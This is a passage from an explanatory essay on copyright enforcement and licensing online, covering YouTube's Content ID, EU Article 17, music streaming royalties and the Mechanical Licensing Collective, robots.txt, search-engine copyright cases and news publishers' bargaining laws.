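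Of the uploaders who lost a dispute, 94% did not appeal, although 54% of appeals succeeded. Those who appealed probably had better cases than those who gave up, so the success rate does not apply to everyone. But even people with good cases had reason not to appeal, because losing could mean the video's removal and a strike against the account. Pixel Envy's *YouTube’s Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online* quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation's description of video makers who give up the income from a video, or avoid fair uses altogether, to protect their accounts.

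Fingerprint matching cannot recognise fair use, so a critic's lawful video review may receive a copyright claim for including a film clip. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) gives this as a reason to think false claims outnumber successful disputes.

### False owners and missed copies

A fingerprint shows whose reference file a video matches, but not whether the person who supplied the file owns the work. Sebastian Tomczak, an Australian musician, uploaded ten hours of white noise he had made himself, and by January 2018 the video had received five copyright claims. In another case, a news channel supplied a broadcast that included NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover. Content ID then placed claims on videos from other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's own.

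Those claims may have been honest mistakes, but other claimants have used the system to steal. In 2021 American prosecutors charged Jose Teran and Webster Batista with taking advertising revenue by posing as representatives of music owners, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. The men looked for Latin American songs whose revenue nobody was collecting and claimed more than 50,000 of them. They got access to Content ID through a company that managed it for other rights holders. The scheme took in about $23 million over more than four years. Both men pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a judge sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison.

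YouTube says that it limits access to Content ID because one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. Small rights holders must therefore pay a company with access to act for them or search by hand. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested the system independently of YouTube in *Out of Tune?*. They uploaded several thousand videos in private mode, so that nobody else could watch them, and compared the claims they received with the copyright status of the works. They received claims on 45% of the videos that should not have drawn one and no claim on 45% of those that should have.

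The researchers found the matching technology advanced and blamed the rules around it. Copyright trolls, who claim works they don't own, drove the false claims, and major labels got better protection than independent ones. Because the researchers chose what to upload, their 45% figure can't be applied to all of YouTube's 2.5 billion claims, but it does show that the dispute rate of half a percent is a poor measure of accuracy.

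Films get past Content ID too. A researcher found pirated films and television programmes on YouTube with more than 250 million views in total, including Disney's remake of *Lilo & Stitch*, which appeared within days of its release in May 2025. YouTube replied that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in a year, according to TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows*. That figure doesn't show how many copies the system missed.

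### Europe's Article 17

Record companies accepted money from Content ID but complained that YouTube paid lower royalties than Spotify, a difference they called the "value gap." A rights holder that refused Spotify's terms could keep its music off the service, but one that refused YouTube's could only send takedown notices while users kept uploading its music. In 2019 the European Union tried to close the gap by changing who was liable for users' uploads.

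Under Article 17 of the EU's copyright directive, a large platform that shows users' uploads to the public counts as using the works itself, so it needs a licence. Without one, it is liable unless it can show that it made its best efforts to get permission and to block works that rights holders had identified, and that it acted quickly on notices and tried to keep removed works from returning. Services less than three years old with annual turnover below €10 million need only seek licences and act on notices. If they have more than five million monthly visitors, they must also try to prevent repeat uploads.

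The directive does not mention filters. Opponents argued that a platform with millions of uploads could block identified works only by filtering, and that filters would also block parodies and quotations. About five million people signed a petition against the directive, and on 23 March 2019 tens of thousands marched against it, mainly in Germany. Supporters replied that the platforms already ran filters on their own terms, and that creators needed the power to bargain over those terms. The European Parliament approved the directive three days after the marches, by 348 votes to 274.

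Lawmakers had tried to meet the objection by adding that platforms must not block lawful uploads, that users may quote, criticise and parody, and that a person must review contested removals. These safeguards were hard to reconcile with the duty to block. Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the filtering duties. In April 2022 the court upheld them, though it accepted that large platforms would in practice have to use automatic filters. It held that filters must be able to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads, and that platforms need not block material if judging its legality would require an independent assessment.

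A 2021 German law turned these principles into numerical limits. It presumes that an upload is lawful if it combines less than half of an existing work with other material and uses no more than 15 seconds of film or sound, 160 characters of text or a picture of 125 kilobytes. Such an upload normally stays online while the platform considers a complaint. The limits are workable because software can measure a clip's length, but length is a crude test of whether something is a quotation. A critic who needs 20 seconds has to flag the use as permitted.

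Paul Keller, a copyright campaigner, argued in Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* that YouTube's figures proved overblocking was real. The successful disputes show that many claims were wrong, but most claims redirect the income from a video and leave the video online. Grosse Ruse-Khan noted in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online* that the debate had concentrated on blocking and neglected the redirected income. A rule against blocking parodies does not help a comedian whose parody stays online while its income goes to a film studio.

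Member states had until June 2021 to write the directive into national law, and the last did so in 2024, 19 years after YouTube's launch. Rosenblatt and Singer report that its main effect has been higher royalties in the contracts that platforms signed around the time it passed, and new licensing deals as far away as India. Their evidence comes partly from the music publishers' trade body, which had campaigned for Article 17. The claim is still plausible, because a platform that is liable without a licence has a strong reason to pay more for one.

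### The American staydown bills

American rights holders wanted a similar change, called "notice and staydown". A service that received a notice would have to block future uploads of the work, so the composer in the earlier example would need to complain only once. Senator Thom Tillis proposed this in the Digital Copyright Act of 2021. Technology companies opposed it, and critics said a service could find repeat uploads only by scanning everything its users uploaded. The Copyright Office had considered the idea in 2020 and concluded only that it deserved further study.

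The SMART Copyright Act of 2022 would have used the DMCA's unused clause on standard technical measures. The Copyright Office would have designated the measures itself instead of waiting for the industries to agree on them, and services hosting public content would have had to make reasonable efforts to accommodate them. The bill's sponsors had in mind the kind of matching that YouTube already did.

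EFF argued that mandatory filters would secure YouTube's dominance because no competitor could afford to build such a system and pay rights holders on the same scale. By then, Google had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its copyright tools. A law could exempt small services, as Article 17 partly does, but a growing company would face the full cost once it passed the threshold. Neither American proposal became law. Rosenblatt and Singer write that by 2023 the copyright industries had turned their attention to generative AI.

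## Streaming: licences in place of lawsuits

Spotify and similar services choose their own catalogues, unlike YouTube, so the safe harbour does not cover them and they need permission before they play a song. Record companies sold them licences instead of suing them out of business. Even so, by Rosenblatt and Singer's count, the law took 17 years to settle, from 2001 to 2018, largely because the services had no reliable way to find out which songwriters to pay.

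### The labels' own services

In December 2001, months after Napster went offline, the five major labels launched two subscription services that played songs on request. Three of the labels co-owned MusicNet with the software company RealNetworks, and the other two owned pressplay. Peters, who worked for Warner Music at the time, recalls that each label licensed its recordings only to the service it partly owned. A customer who wanted music from all five labels therefore needed two subscriptions, while file-sharing networks offered nearly everything for free. The labels had sold both services by 2005.

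In July 2002 Rhapsody, from a start-up called Listen.com, became the first such service with licences from all the major labels, but it did not spread widely either. Subscribers had to listen at a computer with a home internet connection. They also had to pay about $10 a month for music that disappeared when they stopped paying, and few people had ever bought music that way.

Apple released the iPhone in June 2007, and by the end of the decade American mobile networks were fast enough to stream good-quality music to phones. Spotify opened in Europe in October 2008, added phone apps in 2009 and reached the United States in July 2011. People could use it for free, with advertisements and some restrictions, before deciding whether to subscribe. Its active users grew from 15 million in 2010 to 60 million by early 2015, and about a quarter of them paid.

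### Two copyrights in every track

A recorded song carries two copyrights. One covers the recording and usually belongs to a record label. The other covers the composition (the words and music) and belongs to the songwriters or their publishers. When someone streams Whitney Houston's "I Will Always Love You", her label earns money from the recording and Dolly Parton, who wrote the song, earns money from the composition.

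Streaming services negotiated with the labels for the rights to recordings. For compositions, they needed both a performance licence, which collecting bodies such as ASCAP and BMI sold in bulk, and a "mechanical" licence (the term dates from the piano roll) to make copies. The mechanical licence was compulsory, but a service had to obtain it one song at a time.

The labels had found and paid the songwriters for CDs, but they did not do this for streaming. They sent the services recordings labelled with details such as the title and performer, typically without the information needed to identify the songwriters and their shares.

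In 2001 the music publishers would not let the labels clear songs for streaming through the Harry Fox Agency, the usual clearing house for mechanical licences. Peters's team at Warner mailed thousands of notices, song by song, with very little success. The publishers, who had been held to 2 cents a song from 1909 to 1978, wanted better rates. In December 2001 they agreed to license in bulk through the agency, but the two sides did not agree on a rate until 2008. Each major label had a sister company in music publishing, so the same corporate groups had interests on both sides.

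### One song before the reform

Suppose Ana and Ben write a song together and a singer records it for a small label. Ana's publisher has registered her half of the song, but Ben has no publisher and hasn't registered his half. The label sends the recording to Spotify and other services, which pay the label a share of their revenue under its contract.

Each service then has to find the songwriters. It hires the Harry Fox Agency or a competitor to search a database for the composition that matches the recording. The agent finds Ana's publisher but not Ben. Ana's publisher gets a licence request and a royalty, while Ben's money stays with the service. The service streams the song anyway, so it is copying Ben's work without a valid licence.

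Each service paid for much the same search for song owners, because their catalogues were nearly identical. Labels released tens of thousands of records a year in the CD era, but by the late 2010s the services were receiving tens of thousands of tracks a day. The agents' databases were incomplete, and some songs came out before their writers had agreed on how to split the income. An international project to build a single ownership database failed in the early 2010s, and proposals to track payments with blockchains proved impractical.

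### From the 2006 bill to the 2018 act

Congress considered a remedy as early as 2006. The proposed Section 115 Reform Act would have given each service one blanket licence for compositions and appointed an agent to distribute the money. Publishers, services and other interested groups could not agree on the details, and streaming earned so little then that they had no pressing reason to compromise.

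By the middle of the 2010s streaming was becoming the music industry's main source of income, and songwriters noticed that they were missing payments. David Lowery, singer of the rock band Cracker, had already complained that the internet radio service Pandora paid him $16.89 for playing his song "Low" a million times. At the end of 2015 he brought a class action against Spotify over unlicensed compositions, seeking at least $150 million. In March 2016 Spotify reached a $30 million settlement with the National Music Publishers' Association. Many publishers accepted it, but others sued. In 2018 a court approved a settlement of about $43 million in the class action that Lowery and another songwriter, Melissa Ferrick, had brought.

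In these cases, statutory damages could reach $150,000 for a song with a few dollars in unpaid royalties. Wixen Music Publishing sued Spotify on 29 December 2017 for at least $1.6 billion over more than 10,000 songs. It filed then because a bill before Congress would end such claims for anyone who sued after 1 January 2018.

That bill became the Music Modernization Act. The Copyright Office had proposed blanket licensing in a 2015 report that called the existing system "administratively daunting—if not Sisyphean" for the services. Perlmutter (2026), the head of the Copyright Office, told the Senate that the Office and Congress then spent three years discussing the proposal with the industry. The publishers' association and the streaming services' trade body worked out the terms, and Congress passed the act in September 2018.

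The services got a single licence for all compositions and protection from statutory damages over past mistakes, provided they had tried to find the owners and handed over the royalties they had been unable to pay. The publishers and songwriters got a collecting body, the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), which they would run and the services would fund. It opened in January 2021. The services have spent a quarter of a billion dollars on it, according to *U.S. Copyright Office’s Redesignation of the MLC and DLC* (2026), a statement from their trade body, DIMA.

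### The same song after the reform

Spotify now has a licence for Ana and Ben's song even if nobody can find Ben. Once a month it reports every play in the United States to the MLC and pays the royalties due. The MLC looks up the composition in its publicly searchable database, pays Ana's publisher, and records Ben's half as unclaimed. If Ben finds the song in the database and claims his share, the MLC pays him the royalties that have built up.

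On 14 July, the MLC paid songwriters for streams from April 2026, according to its *July 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026). Streaming services reported $86.8 million in royalties for that round, and the MLC matched nearly 83% of the money, about $72 million, to registered songs. Of the matched money, the MLC paid out $63.6 million, and another $1.7 million fell under separate contracts between services and publishers. The remaining $7 million or so belonged to songs the MLC had identified but could not fully pay for, probably because some shares were unclaimed or in dispute.

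The MLC searches again for matches as owners register more songs. It matched about 80% of the royalties in its first round in April 2021, according to MusicRow's *Mechanical Licensing Collective Completes First Royalty Distribution* (2021), and its average match rate across all periods is now above 92%. BMI's *Review Your Songs Today To See if You're Eligible for Royalties* (2026) reports that the MLC had distributed more than $4 billion by August 2026.

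Matching a song does not guarantee that its writers get paid. In February 2026 the MLC still held $614.9 million from streaming since 2021, according to The MLC's *2025 Annual Royalty Recap*:

| Why the money had not been paid | Amount | Share of all royalties processed |
|---|---:|---:|
| No match between the recording and a registered song | $328.2 million | 7.8% |
| Song identified, but some shares unclaimed | $260.5 million | 6.2% |
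| Ownership disputes and other legal holds | $26.2 million | 0.6% |

Roughly one dollar in seven had not reached a songwriter or publisher, although some of that money was recent and the MLC will find more of the owners.

### The money from before 2021

In February 2021 the services gave the MLC $424,384,787 in royalties they had collected but never paid, according to Billboard's *The MLC Receives Over $424M in Unmatched 'Black Box' Streaming Royalties*. IPWatchdog reports that twenty services, including Spotify and Apple Music, took part to qualify for the limit on their liability. The MLC now puts the total at $397 million, and Interspace Music attributes the reduction to changes in royalty rates.

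By May 2026 the MLC had paid out nearly $236 million, or 59%, of the historical royalties, according to its *May 2026 Historical Royalties Update* (2026). It had distributed 97% of the money owed for 2008 to 2012, but only 56% for 2013 to 2017 and nearly 60% for 2018 to 2020. About $161 million remained. The MLC paid out $1.9 million of the historical royalties in May and $615,000 in July. Even at the May rate, finding and paying the owners of the rest would take about seven years.

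The act limits how long the MLC can search. In *Looking Ahead* (2026), the MLC explains that from 2027 it will share out the leftover money from 2021 onwards in proportion to what each publisher and songwriter has already received from each service, and then turn to the older money. A publisher that received 20% of the identified royalties from a service will get about 20% of the unidentified ones. If Ben never claims his half of the song, the services will have paid everything they owed, but most of his money will probably go to large publishers that had nothing to do with the song.

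The first such payment should be fairly small. In August 2026, less than $7 million remained of the original pool of more than $53 million from January 2021 streams.

The Copyright Office reviewed the system in 2026 and called it a great success, but asked the MLC to disclose more about its match rates and investments. Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC’s designation* describes two disputes that the licence did not prevent. The MLC sued Spotify in May 2024 after the company added audiobooks to its Premium subscriptions and reclassified them as "bundles", a category with a lower royalty rate for songwriters. A judge dismissed the claims in January 2025 but later allowed an amended complaint. The MLC and Pandora disagree over whether the licence covers Pandora's free radio service.

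These disputes are about how much a licensed service owes, and the law assigns them to the Copyright Royalty Board, three federal judges who set rates for five years at a time. In October 2026 Spotify, Apple, Amazon, Pandora and Google filed their proposals for 2028 to 2032 (Music Business Worldwide, *Here's exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want*, 2026). The process is slow. In July 2026 the MLC was still distributing corrections to royalties from early 2022, because the services had paid at the old rates before the final ones came out.

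### Did streaming replace piracy?

In 2014 Spotify's chief executive, Daniel Ek, said the company had paid out $2 billion for listening that would otherwise have earned artists little or nothing. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015) tested this claim in *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage* by combining Spotify's weekly figures for its most popular songs with digital sales in 21 countries and with BitTorrent downloads of music by 8,000 artists.

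Comparing individual songs or artists was misleading because popular music is streamed, bought and pirated more than obscure music, so streaming seemed to increase both sales and piracy. The economists therefore checked whether total sales and piracy in a country fell as Spotify grew there. They estimated that 47 additional streams replaced one pirated download and 137 replaced one paid download.

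The record industry earned about 0.7 cents per stream and 82 cents per downloaded track. The 137 streams that replaced one sale brought in about 96 cents, slightly more than the sale would have, and also replaced nearly three pirated copies. Aguiar and Waldfogel concluded that streaming had left the industry's revenue roughly unchanged. Piracy had fallen, but not all of Ek's $2 billion was new money, since some of those listeners would have bought the songs.

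The published version, *As streaming reaches flood stage, does it stimulate or depress music sales?* (2018), used a much lower payment of about 0.2 cents per stream and still found that gains and losses roughly balanced. At that rate, streaming breaks even only if it takes about 380 streams to displace a sale, so the result depends heavily on both the payment and the displacement rate. The method also assumes that nothing else changed sales and piracy as Spotify spread. The piracy figures covered only BitTorrent and stopped in 2013.

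The industry's later growth is harder to explain as streams simply replacing sales. Peters reports that worldwide revenue from recorded music fell from about $21 billion in 2000 to $13 billion in 2014, then rose to $29.6 billion in 2024. Inflation accounts for part of that rise, and $21 billion in 2000 was worth about $38 billion in 2024 dollars.

Film and television piracy, by contrast, has grown since 2020. MUSO, a London company that tracks pirate websites, counted 130 billion visits in 2020, 229 billion in 2023 and 216 billion in 2024. Television accounted for nearly half of the 2024 visits, comics and books for almost a third, and music for well under a tenth. Because the totals include other media and a visit is not the same as a film watched, these figures show the direction of film and television piracy better than its size.

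Piracy rose again as studios moved their films and series to their own services. Disney+ opened in November 2019 and HBO Max in May 2020, and other studios followed. A music subscriber finds nearly the same songs on every service, but someone who wants to follow several popular series may need four or five subscriptions. Splitting films and series between services repeated the problem of MusicNet and pressplay, despite better technology. This split probably explains some of the return to piracy, though higher prices and the pandemic may also have contributed.

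### Convenience or legal pressure

Vázquez (2025), a law professor who worked for Virgin Music in the 1990s, argues in *Could AI music be the industry's next Napster moment?* that lawsuits did not stop illegal downloading, and that the industry recovered because people paid once legal music was affordable and easy to use. Rhapsody's history supports part of this account. The service had all the major labels' music and the courts had closed Napster, but it stayed small until listeners could use it on portable devices.

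Peters gives more credit to copyright law, which gets owners "a seat at the table" when a new technology arrives. Since 1995 American law has required on-demand services to get each label's permission to stream its recordings, with no compulsory licence they can use instead. The rulings against Napster and Grokster also showed investors the legal risk of going ahead without permission. Spotify had licences from the major labels when it opened in Europe, and negotiated with them for years before opening in the United States.

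Convenience explains why people moved to licensed services better than it explains how much those services paid. YouTube was at least as convenient as Spotify and had more users, but it paid the labels less because they could not keep their music off YouTube. This difference in payment is known as the "value gap". Legal pressure could make a service pay, but it could not make people subscribe to an inconvenient one such as pressplay.

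Songwriters could not withhold their songs, because the licence was compulsory. Their leverage was the threat of damages, which they had only because the services had failed to license each song properly. The 2018 act removed that threat and gave songwriters a collecting body that the services had to fund.

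## Search engines: indexing by default, with a way to opt out

Search engines copied the web first and left it to owners to object, whereas Spotify needed permission before it could play a song. A search engine's crawler follows links from page to page. The engine stores a copy of each page, indexes its words, and answers a query with a list of titles and links. Under each title it shows a snippet, a line or two from the page. In the 2000s Google, Yahoo and MSN also offered a "Cached" link to their stored copy of the whole page. Image search shows thumbnails, small copies of pictures from other people's sites, and Google Books holds scans of entire printed books. Search engines needed either permission or a defence such as fair use for all this copying.

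### Robots.txt from 1994 to 2022

The web's opt-out signal was created to manage crawlers, not to protect copyright. In 1993 and 1994 crawlers were flooding web servers with requests or visiting unsuitable pages, such as those where a visit could cast a vote. Martijn Koster, who ran a website, proposed that each site keep a text file of instructions for crawlers at a fixed address. Members of a mailing list for crawler authors agreed on the format on 30 June 1994. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) acknowledged that it was "not enforced by anybody". Three days after the agreement, Koster reported in *ANNOUNCE* (1994) that the developers of most crawlers in operation had already adopted the format or promised to.

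Suppose a recipe site wants to keep its members' pages out of search results and its photographs out of Google's image search. Its robots.txt file could contain these lines:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/
Allow: /members/join.html

User-agent: Googlebot-Image
Disallow: /
```

`User-agent: *` opens a group of rules for every crawler that the file does not name elsewhere. `Disallow: /members/` is a request not to fetch any page in the members' folder. `Allow: /members/join.html` makes an exception for the sign-up page. Both rules match that page, and the longer one applies. `User-agent: Googlebot-Image` opens a separate group for Google's picture crawler, and `Disallow: /` is a request to stay off the whole site, since every path on the site begins with a slash. The picture crawler follows only its own group. Google's ordinary crawler has no group here, so it follows the general rules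 and can still index the recipes.

By 2019 about half a billion websites relied on robots.txt, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019), but no standards body had adopted it and programmers interpreted it differently. Google worked with Koster and others on a fuller version, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published it in September 2022 as *Robots Exclusion Protocol*. The new version resolves cases that the 1994 text left open. For example, if a server fails when a crawler requests the file, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits.

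Compliance remained voluntary. Koster and his co-authors wrote that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and they advised site owners who need to keep visitors out to use a real security measure, such as a password. They warned that a robots.txt file is public, so listing a private folder in it reveals its location.

### Thumbnails and copies on other people's sites

Leslie Kelly, a photographer of the American West, sued Arriba Soft in 1999 after its image search engine copied 35 of his pictures. Arriba's crawler downloaded each picture at full size, made a thumbnail and deleted the full-size copy. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corporation* (2003), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the thumbnails were fair use. It called the use "transformative", meaning that it gave the pictures a new purpose, which was to help people find things rather than to be looked at for their own sake. The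 thumbnails also lost so much detail when enlarged that nobody would use them in place of the originals.

The judges did not decide whether Arriba could also display Kelly's full-size pictures inside its own pages. They had ruled against Arriba on that point in 2002, but withdrew the opinion because neither side had asked the trial judge to decide it.

When Kelly complained, Arriba deleted the thumbnails and stopped crawling his sites. He then identified more of his pictures on other people's sites in his lawsuit, and Arriba had to exclude those sites too. Robots.txt has the same weakness. Its rules apply only to the site that posts them, so a photographer can't use it to keep crawlers away from copies of her pictures on other people's sites.

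This weakness mattered more to Perfect 10, which sold subscriptions to pictures of nude models. Other sites had posted copies of its pictures, and Google's image search indexed those. A trial judge ordered Google to stop showing the thumbnails, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order in 2007. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc.*, the judges found Google's use "highly transformative" because a thumbnail points the user to a source of information. Perfect 10 had also begun selling small pictures for mobile phones, which Google's thumbnails could have replaced. The judges treated that harm as hypothetical because Perfect 10 had no evidence that anyone had used the thumbnails that way.

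Google won only in part, because the Ninth Circuit sent back to the lower court the question of whether Google contributed to infringement by linking to sites that showed the full-size pictures (Seager and Silverman 2007, *9th Circuit Finds Google Not Liable for Copyright Infringement*).

### When silence counts as consent

Blake Field, a Nevada lawyer and writer, sued Google over its "Cached" links in April 2004. He had written 51 works in three days that January, registered each one separately, and posted them on a new website with a robots.txt file that allowed every crawler. He asked for $50,000 per work, or $2.55 million. He knew he could use a "no-archive" tag to tell Google not to offer cached copies, and he left it out on purpose. Google removed the cached links as soon as it heard about the lawsuit.

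Judge Robert Jones of the federal district court in Nevada ruled for Google on every ground it raised in *Blake A. Field v. Google, Inc* (2006). He found that the user who clicked on a cached link made the copy, so Google had not infringed directly. Even if it had, Field had given it an implied licence by staying silent when he knew Google would take his silence as permission. Jones also found that the cached copies were fair use, partly because they let people read pages that were offline, and that the safe harbour for temporary storage protected Google from damages.

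The ruling is weaker support for indexing in general than it appears. Field had admitted that he wanted to make money from Google's standard practice, and he did not challenge the initial copy made by Google's crawler. The implied licence depended on his knowing about the tag, so Google's defence would have been weaker against a poet who had never heard of it. But Proskauer's *Parker v. Search Engines Part II* (2008) describes a later case in which a judge applied the same reasoning to an author who had not used robots.txt. That judge let part of the claim continue because a lawsuit might itself withdraw the implied licence, and a search engine that kept the copies afterwards could then be liable.

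### Google Books

Printed books have no equivalent of a robots.txt file. In 2004 Google announced agreements with several large research libraries to scan their collections, and it did not ask the copyright owners first. The Authors Guild and a group of publishers sued in 2005. Google eventually scanned more than 20 million books, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc.*

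In 2008 the two sides proposed a settlement that went far beyond search. Google would pay $60 for each book it had scanned and could sell access to scanned books, including through subscriptions. Samuelson explains that a new registry would collect 63% of the revenue for copyright owners and Google would keep the rest. Because this was a class action, the deal would have bound every affected owner who did not opt out, including people who had never heard of it.

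Judge Denny Chin rejected the deal on 22 March 2011. He wrote in *The Authors Guild et al. v. Google Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York) that a universal digital library would benefit many people but that the agreement "would simply go too far". He also thought it "incongruous with the purpose of the copyright laws" to make owners come forward after Google had copied their books without asking, as quoted in *GBS* (2011), a post on the blog Scrivener's Error. The American Constitution Society (2011) reported that Chin suggested letting owners opt in instead, but the parties never agreed on such a version. The publishers settled privately with Google in 2012, and the authors continued the lawsuit.

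Without a deal, Chin had to rule on fair use, and in *The Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc* (2013) he decided for Google. The appeals court in New York agreed in October 2015. Stanford's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* summarises the holding that the scanning, the search function and the display of snippets were all fair use. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2016.

Google's restrictions helped it win. A search showed up to three snippets of about an eighth of a page each, and Google permanently hid one snippet on every page and one page in every ten, according to Weintraub's *When Copying is Not Copyright Infringement*. The plaintiffs' researchers spent weeks trying to piece books together from snippets and never recovered more than 16% of a text. Google also offered an opt-out for printed books, removing them from snippet view at the owner's request.

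The authors received nothing, although the rejected deal would have paid for each scanned book. Google got its search engine for books but not the right to sell them. The lawsuit lasted more than ten years, and Samuelson notes that everyone was using the service by the time the courts ruled on fair use.

### The Belgian newspapers

Copiepresse, which managed copyright for Belgium's French- and German-language newspapers, sued Google over the extracts on Google News and the cached articles in its search engine. A Brussels court ordered Google to remove the newspapers' articles in September 2006 and confirmed the order in February 2007, with a penalty of €25,000 a day. An appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2011. Google argued, as it had against Field, that the newspapers could have used robots.txt or a no-archive tag. The judges replied that copyright requires permission in advance, so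 an owner who fails to object has not consented.

In July 2011 Google dropped the newspapers from its search results as well as from Google News. The publishers called this retaliation, while Google said it was obeying the judgment they had won. The publishers still needed the readers Google sent them, and Google restored the newspapers within days, once they had agreed not to claim penalties for being listed. In the December 2012 settlement of the lawsuit, Google paid the publishers' legal costs and agreed to buy advertising in their newspapers, but it did not pay for the articles.

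Other European judges came closer to the American view. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2010 that an artist who put pictures online without using the available ways to block search engines had in effect consented to their display as thumbnails.

### Why search crawlers complied

No statute required search engines to follow robots.txt, but most site owners wanted the visitors that search engines sent. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined the million most visited websites and found that 4.0% disallowed Google's search crawler entirely, a share that had barely changed since 2023. They found that 10.6% disallowed OpenAI's training crawler, which sends back few readers. Google could respect every refusal and lose little from an index of billions of pages.

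The search market was also concentrated, with Google, Yahoo and MSN handling more than 80% of searches when Field sued. Their crawlers identified themselves by name, so if one ignored robots.txt, a site owner could see its visits in the server's records, block it and complain publicly. Google also had a legal reason to comply, because its implied-licence defence against Field depended on its honouring requests not to copy.

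Early adoption of robots.txt was modest. In *A Large-Scale Study of Robots.txt* (2007), Sun, Zhuang and Giles checked 7,593 websites five times between December 2005 and October 2006. The share with a robots.txt file rose from 35% to 38.5%, and newspapers used it most, at 46%. Many files were badly written, and 282 contained ambiguous rules. The three big search engines kept stored copies of the files, so they sometimes missed a change, and a few forbidden links appeared in their results, apparently by mistake rather than on purpose.

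Sun, Councill and Giles tested crawlers in *The Ethicality of Web Crawlers* (2010) by setting up websites with different robots.txt rules and recording which crawlers broke them. Most commercial crawlers behaved well overall, but many consistently broke or misread particular rules. The test could count only crawlers that visited the sites and could be recognised, so it probably missed crawlers whose operators had the most to hide.

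The system also favoured Google. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2007), in *Determining bias to search engines from robots.txt*, warned that sites which admit only well-known crawlers could help a few search engines dominate the web. PaDaS Lab's *Different annual statistics of the Common Crawl robots.txt web archives* shows robots.txt files favouring Google's crawlers in both 2016 and 2023. However, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, report that a study of 2.2 million files found roughly equal access for the top two search engines. A newcomer with an unfamiliar name had a harder time getting access, even if it followed the rules.

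Crawlers with other purposes had less reason to comply. Bidder's Edge, which gathered listings from many auction sites, kept copying from eBay after eBay objected, using other computers' addresses to get around eBay's blocks. In 2000 a federal judge ordered it to stop because it was trespassing on eBay's computers. In 2017 the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, said that robots.txt files written for search engines did not suit its purposes and that it was moving towards ignoring them. AI companies' crawlers also have a mixed record of compliance.

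### Payment for news in Germany and Spain

Newspapers wanted the readers Google sent, and they wanted Google to pay for the extracts it showed. The opt-out only let them choose between allowing the extracts for free and disappearing from the results. From 2013, several governments tried to give them more bargaining power.

A German law that took effect in August 2013 let press publishers control how search engines and news aggregators used their articles commercially for a year after publication. It exempted single words and "very small" extracts but did not define "very small". VG Media, a collecting society for about 200 news sites, demanded payment from Google. In October 2014 Google announced that it would show only headlines and links for those sites, and the publishers soon gave it permission to use extracts for free.

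Axel Springer, one of Germany's largest publishers, refused permission for four of its sites but gave in after two weeks. It said traffic from Google's search results had fallen by almost 40% and from Google News by almost 80%. The economists Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil, in *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (2020), estimated that total visits to Springer's sites fell by about 8%. These figures are compatible, since many readers went to the sites directly. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law was unenforceable because Germany had not notified the European Commission before passing it.

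Spain's law, which took effect in January 2015, required aggregators to pay a fee for news extracts and, to prevent publishers from giving in, barred them from waiving it. Google avoided the fee by closing Google News in Spain in December 2014, so even publishers who wanted to be listed for free lost their listings.

Calzada and Gil estimated that the closure cut daily visits to Spanish news sites by 8% to 14%, and more for smaller sites. Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jeno Pal, in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, compared the browsing of Spaniards who had used Google News with that of similar people who had not. The former users read about 20% less news overall, and their page views on publishers' own sites fell by about 10%. Small publishers bore most of the loss, while large ones saw no significant change. Large publishers therefore had less to lose from a fight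 with Google than small ones, though the same law bound both. Google News returned in June 2022, after Spain allowed publishers to negotiate individually.

### The EU press right and the French fines

Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive gave press publishers a similar right for two years after publication, again with an exception for links and "very short extracts". France was the first country to adopt it. Google responded as it had in Germany. From October 2019, it showed extracts from French news sites only if the publishers allowed it for free, and most did.

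This time the competition authority intervened. In April 2020 it found that Google had probably abused its dominance of search, and it ordered the company to negotiate payment in good faith. Google could not reduce a publisher's visibility during the negotiations, so it could not repeat the tactic that had worked against Axel Springer. In January 2021 Google signed an agreement with an association of French newspapers, and Reuters reported that it would pay 121 publications $76 million over three years.

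In July 2021 France's competition authority fined Google €500 million for failing to negotiate in good faith. It fined Google another €250 million in March 2024, partly because Google had used publishers' articles to train its chatbot Bard without telling them. The fines went to the French state, so the newspapers received far less than Google paid. But French publishers, who had an active competition authority, got contracts that German publishers had failed to win with a similar right.

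The two sides also disagree about what news is worth to Google. For about two and a half months from November 2024, Google hid results from EU news publishers from 1% of its users in eight European countries. It reported no change in search advertising revenue and a 0.8% fall in use of its search engine. Google had an interest in a low figure, and a brief test on a small share of users cannot show how many people would leave a search engine that lacked news for years. Searches about news also carry few advertisements, so revenue from them understates how much they help to keep people using Google.

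### Australia's code and Canada's law

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, which became law in February 2021, relied on the threat of arbitration. The government could "designate" a platform, which would then have to bargain with news companies. If they could not agree on a price, each side would submit a final offer and an arbitrator would choose one. This discourages extreme offers, because the arbitrator can choose the other side's.

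Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia but signed deals with publishers instead. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week that February, also taking down pages run by health departments and charities. It restored news after the government agreed to consider a platform's existing deals before designating it. The two companies signed more than 30 deals, which Rod Sims, then chair of the competition regulator, estimated were worth roughly A$200 million a year. The government never designated a platform.

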